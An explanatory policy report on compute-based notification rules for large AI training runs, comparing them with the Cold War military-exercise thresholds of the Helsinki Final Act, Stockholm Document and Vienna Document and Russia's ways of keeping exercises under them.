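# Designing notification rules for large AI training runs that resist evasion

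## What must AI developers report about large training runs?

An AI developer trains a model by running a very large computation, and several governments now impose legal duties based on the size of that computation. Some of these rules require the developer to notify an authority of any computation above a set size, the *notification threshold*. European states have followed a similar rule since the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, notifying one another of military exercises above a set size.

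A reporting threshold gives anyone who would rather not report a reason to stay under it. They can split one large activity into parts that each fall below the threshold, relabel all or part of it as a kind of work the rule doesn't cover, or time its start, growth or end so that notice falls due late or never. States did all three with their exercises. How far AI developers could do the same depends first on what the AI rules require, and most of them require developers to report very little about training itself.

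### Measuring a training run

A *training run* is the computation in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters on data. The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed.

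Most of the operations usually go into pre-training, a long first stage of training on a broad range of text and other data. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually with much less compute. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, the teacher, so a small run can give a model abilities that first took a much larger run to produce. Large runs take place on a *cluster*, a group of AI chips linked to work on one task. Meta used about 16,000 Nvidia chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released for anyone to download in July 2024.

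Two figures are enough for a fair estimate of the compute in a run like that one:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

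6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of California's, 10^26. The formula also shows that Llama 3.1 405B passed the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through the run, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach California's. A developer normally decides the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can usually tell in advance which thresholds a run will cross.

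The estimate covers only pre-training, not later fine-tuning. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the estimate should use the number of active parameters.

### What notice is for

Notification is one of several duties that a law could attach to a threshold. A developer with a duty to notify must give an authority certain information by a deadline, often in confidence, and may then carry on. A duty to publish requires the developer to inform the public, usually when a model is released. A licence is stricter because the developer must wait for permission, which the authority can refuse. A ban prohibits the activity regardless of what the developer files. The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems, such as those that manipulate people in harmful ways, as the European Commission noted in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*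 (2026), but these bans depend on what a system does to people, not on the size of a training run.

Early notice mainly gives a regulator time. An authority that learns of a run months before release can ask how the developer will protect the finished parameters from theft, line up specialists to test the model, and find out whether the developer means to use it internally first. Several of these steps no longer serve a purpose once anyone can download the model. Early notice also looks feasible. Recital 112 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies the duty partly on the ground that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

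Loss, the error in a model's predictions, falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but the ability to do a particular task can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. The article accepts that scoring plays a part, but notes that for many purposes people care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a sum is correct. On either view, a developer cannot determine a model's abilities from its compute budget. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. By itself, a notice can do little more than show the regulator where to look.

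### What the present rules require

Of the AI Act and the three American state laws on large models, only the AI Act requires developers to report a model because its training has reached a certain size. According to the European Commission's guidance, Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so presents "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will.

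The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra obligations no longer apply, but if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. These obligations include testing the model, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft. A European developer who stays under 10^25 FLOP avoids all of them, so it has a stronger incentive to stay under than if the rules required only notification. If the Commission becomes aware of a model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model as presenting systemic risk on its own authority.

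The duty falls on providers, meaning companies that place a model on the EU market, and the European Commission says it covers models "to be placed on the EU market". The Commission reads that phrase broadly, to include access over the internet, downloads, and internal use that is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the Union. But a laboratory that trains a huge model outside Europe and keeps it for its own research does not seem to have to report anything to the Commission.

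In the United States, state law sets these duties. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. This is an *aggregation rule*, which adds related activities together before comparing the total with a threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run in which it intends to use that much compute, but the statute doesn't require it to file anything at that point.

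California requires developers to report at other times. They must publish a report when they release a model, and they must report "critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping its developer's control and causing injury. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This summary could well alert the state to an unreleased model, but it need not mention a training run in progress.

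*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's definitions nearly word for word, but adds a registration duty. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. A new training run changes none of these, so by itself it would not require a new filing.

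New York could close this gap without a new statute. The office that receives the statements can require them to include more information, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Requiring developers to report large runs arguably falls within that power, although a developer might well contest it.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same threshold and a registration duty much like New York's. It is also the first of the three laws to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The audits start in 2028 and test whether a developer complies with the framework and publication rules. An auditor might come across the records of a training run, but the state would not learn of the run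 beforehand.

| Rule | Trigger | Event that creates the duty | Recipient | Deadline | Notice of a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will | European Commission | Without delay, two weeks at most | Yes, for models bound for the EU market |
| California, New York and Illinois | Above 10^26 operations | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | At or before release | No |
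| California, New York and Illinois | Above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Being a large developer | The public | Standing safety framework; changes published within 30 days (Illinois from 2028) | No |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
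| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Same office | Statement on file beforehand; renewal every two years | No, only the developer's identity |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | No |
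| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Emergency Management Agency | Statement on file beforehand; yearly renewal | No, only the developer's identity |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Above 10^26 operations | Training, or planning to train, a model | Department of Commerce | On an ongoing basis | Yes |

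All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to the police or another suitable authority.

The last row of the table covers President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the order contained the first working compute threshold anywhere. It directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports on planned and current training above 10^26 operations, on the security measures around it and on the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. Later state laws did not replace the federal duty to report large training runs.

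Federal law has not displaced the state laws so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal attempts through November 2026. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law this way.

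Congress does have that power, and two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have been working on a bill. Their June draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is narrower than the executive branch's attempts. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what the three state laws cover. In November Trahan called for a softer version that would leave more protective state laws standing. A state that wanted to require notification of training runs would need to word the rule carefully, because a court could plausibly treat it as "risk transparency".

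It is hard to establish how many models these thresholds cover. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the total has grown since. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only a rough extrapolation is possible. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, so if the pace has held, roughly 30 models would be over that threshold by the end of 2026. The article also gives reasons to doubt that this growth could continue, including cost and the supply of chips.

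The European figures for this comparison are missing too. Providers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office reports that it has "received information" from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but it does not give the number of notifications. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which would let outsiders compare the declared models with a count like Epoch AI's. For now, a gap between the two would prove little, because providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

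### Concealment, lawful avoidance and honest doubt

A missing notification can have quite different causes, and a rule-drafter who treats them all as cheating will write a bad rule.

The simplest form of evasion is concealment, where a developer knows that its run is above the threshold and that the law requires a notice, but stays silent or files something false. Redrafting the threshold will not prevent this. The authority needs a way to find the run and a penalty that outweighs what the developer gains by hiding it.

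Developers can also avoid reporting duties lawfully. Suppose a company would have liked to train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but settles for 9 × 10^25 because the duties begin at 10^26. It ends up with a somewhat weaker model, but it has hidden nothing and broken no rule, because the legislature chose to exempt smaller runs. A company might instead get the full-sized model by arranging the work so that no single countable piece crosses the threshold. *Compute structuring* is the splitting or altering of computing work to stay below a threshold, and whether it is lawful depends on the text of the rule. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune the same model has crossed the threshold under California's aggregation rule, but would not have under a rule that counted only the original run. Tax lawyers similarly distinguish evasion, which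 is an offence, from avoidance, which is legal until a legislature or a court stops it. The remedy for avoidance is better drafting, through either a wider aggregation rule or an *anti-avoidance clause*, which covers arrangements made to escape a duty.

Honest doubt is probably more common than either of these, if only because there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and omit test runs and fine-tuning, whereas the AI Act also counts other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic training data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on its final run and another 2 × 10^24 generating data for it, the final run alone is below the European threshold, but the total counted under the Act is above it. An engineer who reports only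 the final run in good faith has misunderstood the law, and a heavy fine would mainly lead other developers to hire more lawyers. Clear counting rules and someone at the regulator who answers questions before a run starts would do more good.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year. Among other things, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, and whether anyone else could verify this.

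## How did states keep military exercises below reporting thresholds?

An army moving to an exercise looks much like an army moving to attack. European states agreed to announce their largest exercises so that neighbours would not confuse the two. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, describes the danger as "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". A government that has known for weeks about an exercise across the border has less reason to put its forces on alert when the tanks start to move, and a large unannounced movement becomes a warning sign.

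### The rules from Helsinki to Vienna

Under the Helsinki rules, states were to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and could invite observers if they wished. The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. The commitment was political and not legally binding, according to the short history in the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

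The Stockholm Document of September 1986 covered the whole of Europe as far east as the Urals, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, and doubled the notice period to 42 days. The host had to invite observers to exercises with more than 17,000 troops. The notification threshold was the negotiators' last big dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported at the time that NATO accepted a higher figure than it wanted, and that its military advisers did not expect the difference to matter much.

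Some armies apparently adjusted to the new threshold at once. A writer in the Czech military journal Vojenské rozhledy (1988) complained that NATO members had changed their training so as to have fewer exercises to report. According to the writer, the number of notifiable exercises had fallen from 30 in 1986 to 17. West Germany had cut many of its divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops, and for 1987 it ordered only four above 13,000. The writer, who was on the opposing side of the Cold War, called this concealment. If the figures are right, though, West Germany stayed within the rules by holding smaller exercises, much as an AI developer might settle for a smaller training run.

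The first Vienna Document followed in 1990, and the current version dates from 2011. It has two thresholds, which commentators often treat as one. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state must notify the other states of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, and must also invite them to observe if there are at least 13,000. Equipment can trigger either duty even when few troops take part.

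| Agreement | Notification | Notice period | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Voluntary |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Above 17,000 troops |
| Vienna Document 2011 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 42 days | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |

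The wording around these numbers mattered as much as the numbers. The Stockholm text counts troops together only if they take part in the same exercise "under a single operational command", and the Vienna Document kept that condition. Neighbouring exercises run from separate headquarters therefore count separately. An exercise also becomes notifiable when it reaches the threshold "at any time during the activity", so the threshold applies to the peak number of troops, not the total who take part over the whole exercise.

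Paragraph 32 of the Stockholm Document and paragraph 41 of the Vienna Document also make an exception for a *snap exercise*, one started without advance warning to the troops involved. The state does not have to give 42 days' notice, because telling more than fifty governments in advance would make it hard to surprise its own soldiers. If the exercise is above the threshold, the state must still give notice when the troops begin.

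### Declaring a number just under the line

Each year Russia holds a large strategic exercise, rotating among its military districts, which are regional commands. Zapad takes place in the western district and usually also in Belarus, Kavkaz in the southern district, Tsentr in the central and Vostok in the eastern. A NATO article published after Zapad 2017 lists the troop numbers that the Russian Defence Ministry announced for each exercise from 2008. The numbers were 8,000, 11,900, 8,000, 11,920, 12,500 and 12,700 for the six exercises in the west and south, and 20,000, 12,000, 100,000 and 95,000 for the four in the centre and east. According to the article, the Vienna Document does not cover the central and eastern districts.

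Four of the six western and southern figures lie between 9,000 and 13,000, a range in which a state must announce an exercise but need not invite observers. Military need alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. But the figures weren't necessarily false, because an army can also stay below the observation threshold by holding smaller exercises. Distinguishing false figures from smaller exercises requires an independent count of the troops.

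Two exercises that critics cite, Vostok 2014 and Tsentr 2015, are not evidence of evasion if the Vienna Document did not apply to Russia's eastern and central military districts, because Russia then had no duty to give notice of them. Lee Litzenberger, the deputy US representative to NATO until 2017, used both as examples in *Beyond Zapad 2017* (2017), along with Kavkaz 2016. He wrote that NATO officials had told him that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. Russian media reported around 100,000 troops or more for each of the three once it was under way or over.

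Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for the Zapad 2017 exercise, 300 short of the observation threshold, with 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. Belarus notified the other states, but Russia did not, saying that the part on its own territory was too small.

Before the exercise, senior Western officials spoke of up to 100,000 troops. The Warsaw Institute (2017) reports that the chairman of NATO's Military Committee estimated 70,000 to 100,000, while Ben Hodges, the commander of US ground forces in Europe, estimated "more than 40,000". SpaceWar (2017) quotes Hodges calling his number a guess. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) found no visible evidence for the figure of 100,000 and cites military analyst Michael Kofman's estimate of 45,000. NATO's own article gave a figure of 60,000 to 70,000.

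The most detailed count comes from *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The paper uses open sources and official Russian statements to list the units that took part, and counts about 48,000 troops. About 23,000 of them exercised in the areas officially reserved for Zapad, which is well above the 13,000-troop threshold even without the parallel drills elsewhere.

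Almost all of the gap was on the Russian side of the border. Belarus reported 10,175 troops on its territory near the end of the exercise, and NATO's article estimated about 12,000 there, so the Belarusian declaration was not far off. On Russian territory, the announced figure was 2,500, but estimates run to tens of thousands. Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the Russian army, told the news agency TASS afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise", which he described as vast. His statement is good evidence that the announced figure left out much of what Russian commanders regarded as Zapad, but it is not an admission that they chose the figure to keep observers away.

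The official troop count for the Kavkaz 2008 exercise was 8,000. According to the NATO article, Russian general Yuri Netkachev told a Russian newspaper that such figures were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting foreign observers. Five days after the exercise ended, Russian forces were fighting in Georgia. NATO's table estimates that 40,000 troops took part, but the article gives the same number for the invading force, so the estimate should not count as a separate measurement of the exercise.

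The inflated forecasts for Zapad 2017 let the Kremlin claim credibly that the West had overreacted, as Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) points out. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* called the figure of 100,000 troops a massive exaggeration and the official figure of under 13,000 false. Both judgments seem fair. NATO replied in its article that under the Vienna Document nobody should have to estimate the size of another state's exercise. That is true, but by then the public argument was about Western credibility.

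### Counting only some of the troops

The official figures for Kavkaz 2016 conflict. When the exercise opened on 5 September, the Defence Ministry said it involved about 12,500 troops, according to UNIAN's *Russia begins strategic exercise in Southern Military District* (2016). Four days later Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, said that more than 120,000 people had taken part at different stages in three military districts, according to TASS (2016). But he said no more than 12,500 troops had been engaged at any one time in the Southern Military District, "which does not contradict the Vienna Document".

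The text of the Vienna Document partly supported Gerasimov. Its threshold applies to the number of troops involved at any one time, so ten successive phases with 12,000 troops each would never reach 13,000. But he counted troops in only one district, and by his own account the exercise ran through three. The document's totals are by exercise and command, and district boundaries have no special status in it.

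On 14 September he said instead that the 12,500 were the troops who had taken part in live firing on designated ranges, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Resists Proposed Budget Cuts, Prepares for Major Ground War* (2016). The rules don't support this reading, since they expressly include support troops. Two incompatible explanations in five days suggest that the definition was chosen to fit the number. The article attributes the sudden candour about the larger total to the finance ministry's push for defence cuts, because a huge exercise strengthened the case for more money.

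On 19 September, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu gave a third total of 125,000 troops and 97,000 civilians, or 222,000 people, as reported in TASS's *Defense minister says nearly 100,000 civilians took part in Caucasus-2016 drills* (2016). RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) calls 222,000 the true figure and contrasts it with the 12,500 troops announced. This overstates the discrepancy because the threshold counts only troops. Gerasimov's 120,000 is not quite comparable either, since he included officials from ministries and the central bank. A fair comparison is between the 12,500 troops announced and the figure of about 125,000 that Shoigu gave, though not all of those troops were in the field at once.

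Because 12,500 is above the notification threshold, Russia had to announce Kavkaz 2016, and it did. *Kavkaz 2016*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, notes that Russia also invited foreign military attachés. Litzenberger describes the invitation as window dressing. The Vienna Document requires a host to let observers follow an exercise for as long as it stays above the threshold, but Russia offered a one-day briefing in Crimea, where NATO's attachés would not go.

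### Calling parallel drills unrelated

Reporting thresholds apply to exercises under a single operational command, which gives a state a reason to describe one large exercise as several. According to Igor Sutyagin's commentary for RUSI, Russia held a set of exercises in 2009 under the common name Osen ("Autumn") but declared its parts as three separate exercises, Zapad, Ladoga and Kavkaz. A state can do this without changing the troops, ranges or dates.

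Sutyagin expected the same for Zapad 2017, and listed forces that Russia had not declared as part of it. The commander of the airborne troops had said publicly that three of his divisions would take part. Those divisions and another brigade came to some 19,000 to 20,000 soldiers. Sutyagin also listed 11,700 troops from ground units of the Baltic Fleet and 9,800 from an army corps of the Northern Fleet. He forecast a total of 65,000 to 70,000 troops, but the forces he listed and the 12,700 troops Russia declared add up to only about 54,000, and RUSI later counted 48,000. The statements by Russian commanders are stronger evidence than the forecast, because they show that the officers in charge regarded these forces as part of Zapad.

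Belarus's defence minister said that Zapad would stretch from Belarus to the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia. NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, said that all these activities together "constituted a single strategic exercise". But activities that happen at the same time are not always part of the same exercise. NATO's article lists intercontinental missile launches among the events around Zapad, but adds that Russia may have carried out some of them simply because missiles of that age were due for testing.

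An outsider can see tanks, trains and aircraft, but command arrangements exist mainly in orders and staff plans. If a state says that two neighbouring drills have separate commanders, other states have little evidence to the contrary except careless remarks by generals. Russia could also reorganise the commands themselves. In December 2014 it created a separate military district for the Northern Fleet, and NATO's article argues that this made it much easier to present the northern part of a western exercise as a separate drill. The reform may also have had good military reasons, so it is weak evidence that Russia intended to avoid the thresholds.

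### Starting without warning

Russia's snap exercises became routine after President Putin ordered an increase in readiness in 2013. By Gerasimov's official count, Russia had held 24 on the scale of its annual strategic exercises by November 2017, along with many smaller ones. According to the NATO article, each of the large exercises involved tens of thousands of troops, and the largest reportedly involved about 150,000.

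One of the largest snap exercises began in February 2014 in the Western Military District, which borders Ukraine. According to Litzenberger, it involved 150,000 troops and masked the Russian occupation of Crimea. This is the clearest early case of the exception for snap exercises serving as cover for an attack. Most of the other snap exercises led to no war, which makes it harder for a neighbour to recognise one that will.

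States can also hold a snap exercise close in time to an announced one. From 25 to 31 August 2016, Russia tested the readiness of forces in its southern, western and central districts, and Kavkaz 2016 began five days later. PISM says that Russia did not have to give notice of the August drills, although NATO countries objected to them. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry (2016) described the drills as the first phase of Kavkaz in its *Comment of the MFA of Ukraine on Russia’s large-scale military exercises*. The Russian Defence Ministry came close to agreeing in a statement translated by MEMRI (2016), a media monitoring institute, which called Kavkaz the final phase of a package that included "snap checks of troops' combat readiness due in 2016".

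If the ministry had planned the checks as part of a package, it could have told other governments about them without telling the troops, but the exception doesn't require that. The exception depends on whether the soldiers had warning, so a general staff can prepare a snap exercise for months and still qualify. The ministry's statement therefore shows that it planned the checks, not that it breached the rules.

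States can also announce dates that cover only part of their military activity, without relying on any exception. Russia and Belarus announced Zapad 2017 for 14 to 20 September. Litzenberger reports that signs along Belarus's western border warned residents to keep away between the beginning of August and the end of September, and that Russia appears to have begun mobilising in August. Exercises require preparation, so early movements alone prove little. But when the declared period covers only one week out of eight, other states are notified of the week least likely to surprise them.

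### Russia's defence

Russia has consistently maintained that it kept to the rules. Besides relying on Gerasimov's arithmetic, Russian officials insisted that snap exercises were surprise tests of readiness and that notifying other countries would undermine the tests' value, according to Gabriela Rosa-Hernández (2023), in *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*. That is a sound argument against 42 days' notice but a poor one against notice at the start of an exercise, because the troops already have their orders by then and the surprise is over.

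Russia's critics concede some of this defence. Litzenberger accepts that the Vienna Document allows snap exercises and limits their observation, but complains that Russia abused a permission meant for occasional use. Rosa-Hernández traces many exercises without prior notice to the rule that only land forces under one command count. Much of the Russian practice may well have been lawful avoidance, at least until someone could show that the separate commands were not really separate. This defence does not cover the false figures. If 23,000 troops exercised under one command in the official Zapad areas in 2017, Russia and Belarus had to invite the other states to observe, whatever else was happening in the Arctic.

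For its part, Russia accused 29 states, including the United States and Ukraine, of failing to give certain notifications on time. In March 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of the Russian delegation in Vienna, said Russia had learned from the press that a large multinational exercise, Orion-23, had begun in France. Failing to give notice would be a breach if enough land forces were taking part under one command. Gavrilov's statement, as Rosa-Hernández quotes it, includes no troop numbers, so it doesn't show whether there was a breach.

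NATO members opened some of their large exercises to observers, including Saber Guardian 2017, which involved about 25,000 troops. But an exercise can still seem threatening to the other side even when it has been notified. In *NATO’s Expanding Military Exercises Are Sending Risky Mixed Messages*, Ralph Clem (2017) urged Western governments to examine their own increasingly ambitious training as well as Zapad.

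### From Zapad 2021 to Zapad 2025

For Zapad 2021, Belarus declared no more than 12,800 troops, 2,500 of them Russian. Alexander Taranov (2025) writes in *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* that the real number of Russians in Belarus was probably between 5,000 and 7,200. Taranov took the 100 passenger carriages that had arrived from Russia, according to railway data, and multiplied by the number of soldiers a carriage can hold. This method assumes full carriages and leaves out anyone who came by road or air.

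On the Russian side, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* puts the total at 200,000 and cites Gerasimov as saying that 20,000 troops took part on a single day at one training area, Mulino, east of Moscow. Gerasimov's figure is more damaging than any outside estimate because it is official and covers one place at one time. Unless the troops at Mulino served under more than one command, the exercise there was well above the observation threshold. The same publication still puts Zapad 2017 at 100,000 troops, without explaining how it reached that number.

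In January 2022 Belarus and Russia announced Allied Resolve, a joint exercise in Belarus planned for 1 to 20 February. They treated it as a readiness check and declared no more than 9,000 troops, and Belarus therefore considered that it did not require notification. Taranov counts 638 passenger carriages, enough for roughly 32,000 to 46,000 Russian soldiers. Even half-empty, the carriages would have brought about 16,000. Russia refused a Latvian request to inspect the exercise, citing Covid-19. On 24 February, four days after the exercise's declared end, Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

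The gap in this case is too wide to be explained by a dispute over definitions. What the troops did next leaves little doubt about why Russia wanted them uncounted. It is less clear how much the Belarusian officials who gave out the figure knew.

| Exercise | Official figure beforehand | Later official figure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2016 | 12,500 | 125,000 troops and 97,000 civilians | Not needed |
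| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 10,175 in Belarus alone | 48,000 (RUSI); 60,000–70,000 (NATO) |
| Zapad 2021 | Up to 12,800 | 20,000 at Mulino alone | 200,000 (Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service) |
| Allied Resolve 2022 | Up to 9,000 | None | 32,000–46,000 Russians in Belarus (Taranov) |
| Zapad 2025 | Under 13,000 after a cut | None | About 30,000, of whom 8,000 in Belarus (Lithuanian intelligence) |

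In October 2024 a Belarusian general said that more than 13,000 troops would take part in Zapad 2025, enough to require observers. In May 2025 Belarus announced that it would cut the exercise by almost half and move it away from its western border. Sources disagree about how many troops remained. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) starts from 13,000, which would leave roughly 7,000. Taranov cites an earlier plan for 22,000 to 26,000, and half of that would still be above the notification threshold. By either estimate, Belarus no longer had to invite observers.

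It did so anyway, and said it had notified all participating states. The offer had conditions, at least at first. In February, Belarusian officials had said they would not invite Poland, Latvia or Estonia, which in their view had failed to host Belarusian observers. They later tied invitations to reciprocal treatment. They also complained about Iron Defender-25, a Polish exercise with more than 30,000 troops, and accused Poland of refusing to clarify how large the exercise was.

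The cut in Belarus was real. By 10 September only 88 railway wagons had arrived from Russia, compared with 1,286 for Zapad 2021, and Taranov puts the Russian contingent at 350 to 500 soldiers, far fewer than the 2,000 declared. Belarus presented the reduction as a gesture of goodwill. Taranov thinks Russia couldn't spare the troops from its war in Ukraine, and the European Leadership Network also sees the cut as a necessity presented as a choice. The small Russian contingent was reassuring for a neighbour worried about an invasion, whatever the motive.

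Belarus could show its visitors that few Russian troops had come. But most of the 30,000 troops in the Lithuanian estimate were in Russia, which had stopped accepting Vienna Document inspections in 2022.

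## What could states hide within the limits on military inspections?

Troop figures like those Russia gave for the Zapad exercises are more useful if someone can check them. The Vienna Document gives each participating state the right to send officers to carry out inspections. But no army wants foreign officers on its bases all year, so the states also agreed on how many visits each must accept, how long the visits last and what the visitors may see.

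### Two kinds of visit

In an inspection, the visiting state chooses an area and checks whether any military activity there should have been announced. In an evaluation visit, it checks a single unit at its home base against the data on forces that governments exchange every December.

| | Inspection of an area | Evaluation visit to a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a state must accept each year | Three | One for every 60 units it has declared, up to 15 |
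| Visits it must accept from the same state | One | One, if its quota is below five |
| Notice | Between 36 hours and five days | Several days |
| Time on site | 48 hours | One day |
| What the host may withhold | Sensitive sites within the area | A unit that is unavailable, for example because it is abroad |

The first row is the *inspection quota*, the maximum number of inspections a state must accept in a given period. Anthony writes in *The application of European confidence-building measures and confidence- and security-building measures* that a state has no right to refuse an inspection of an area within the quota. The state may keep inspectors out of ships, vehicles and sensitive places such as defence installations. It must keep these restricted areas as small as possible, and it may not use them to hide an exercise large enough to require notice.

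An inspection team has at most four members. TASS reported that the team Ukraine sent to Russia in March 2014 had two days to inspect about 13,000 square kilometres of the Belgorod and Kursk regions, using cars and a helicopter flight. Three inspections on this scale would cover 39,000 square kilometres, or about one per cent of European Russia, over six days of the year. Inspectors can choose the area well if they already know from satellite images where to look, but they can't keep watching it after they leave.

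### How a quota runs out

All the other participating states, more than fifty in total, share the same three inspections. In 2014, Latvia and Switzerland used the first two on large Russian manoeuvres in the north-west of the country, as Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* (2014) recounts. Other states had also used both of the year's evaluation visits on those manoeuvres. When Russia then seized Crimea and massed troops along the Ukrainian border, only one inspection was left, and Ukraine used it. On 19 March, a Russian official told Interfax, in *Defense Ministry* (2014), that this inspection would be the year's last because the other states had used up their quota. Russia could then refuse every further request for the next nine months without breaking a rule.

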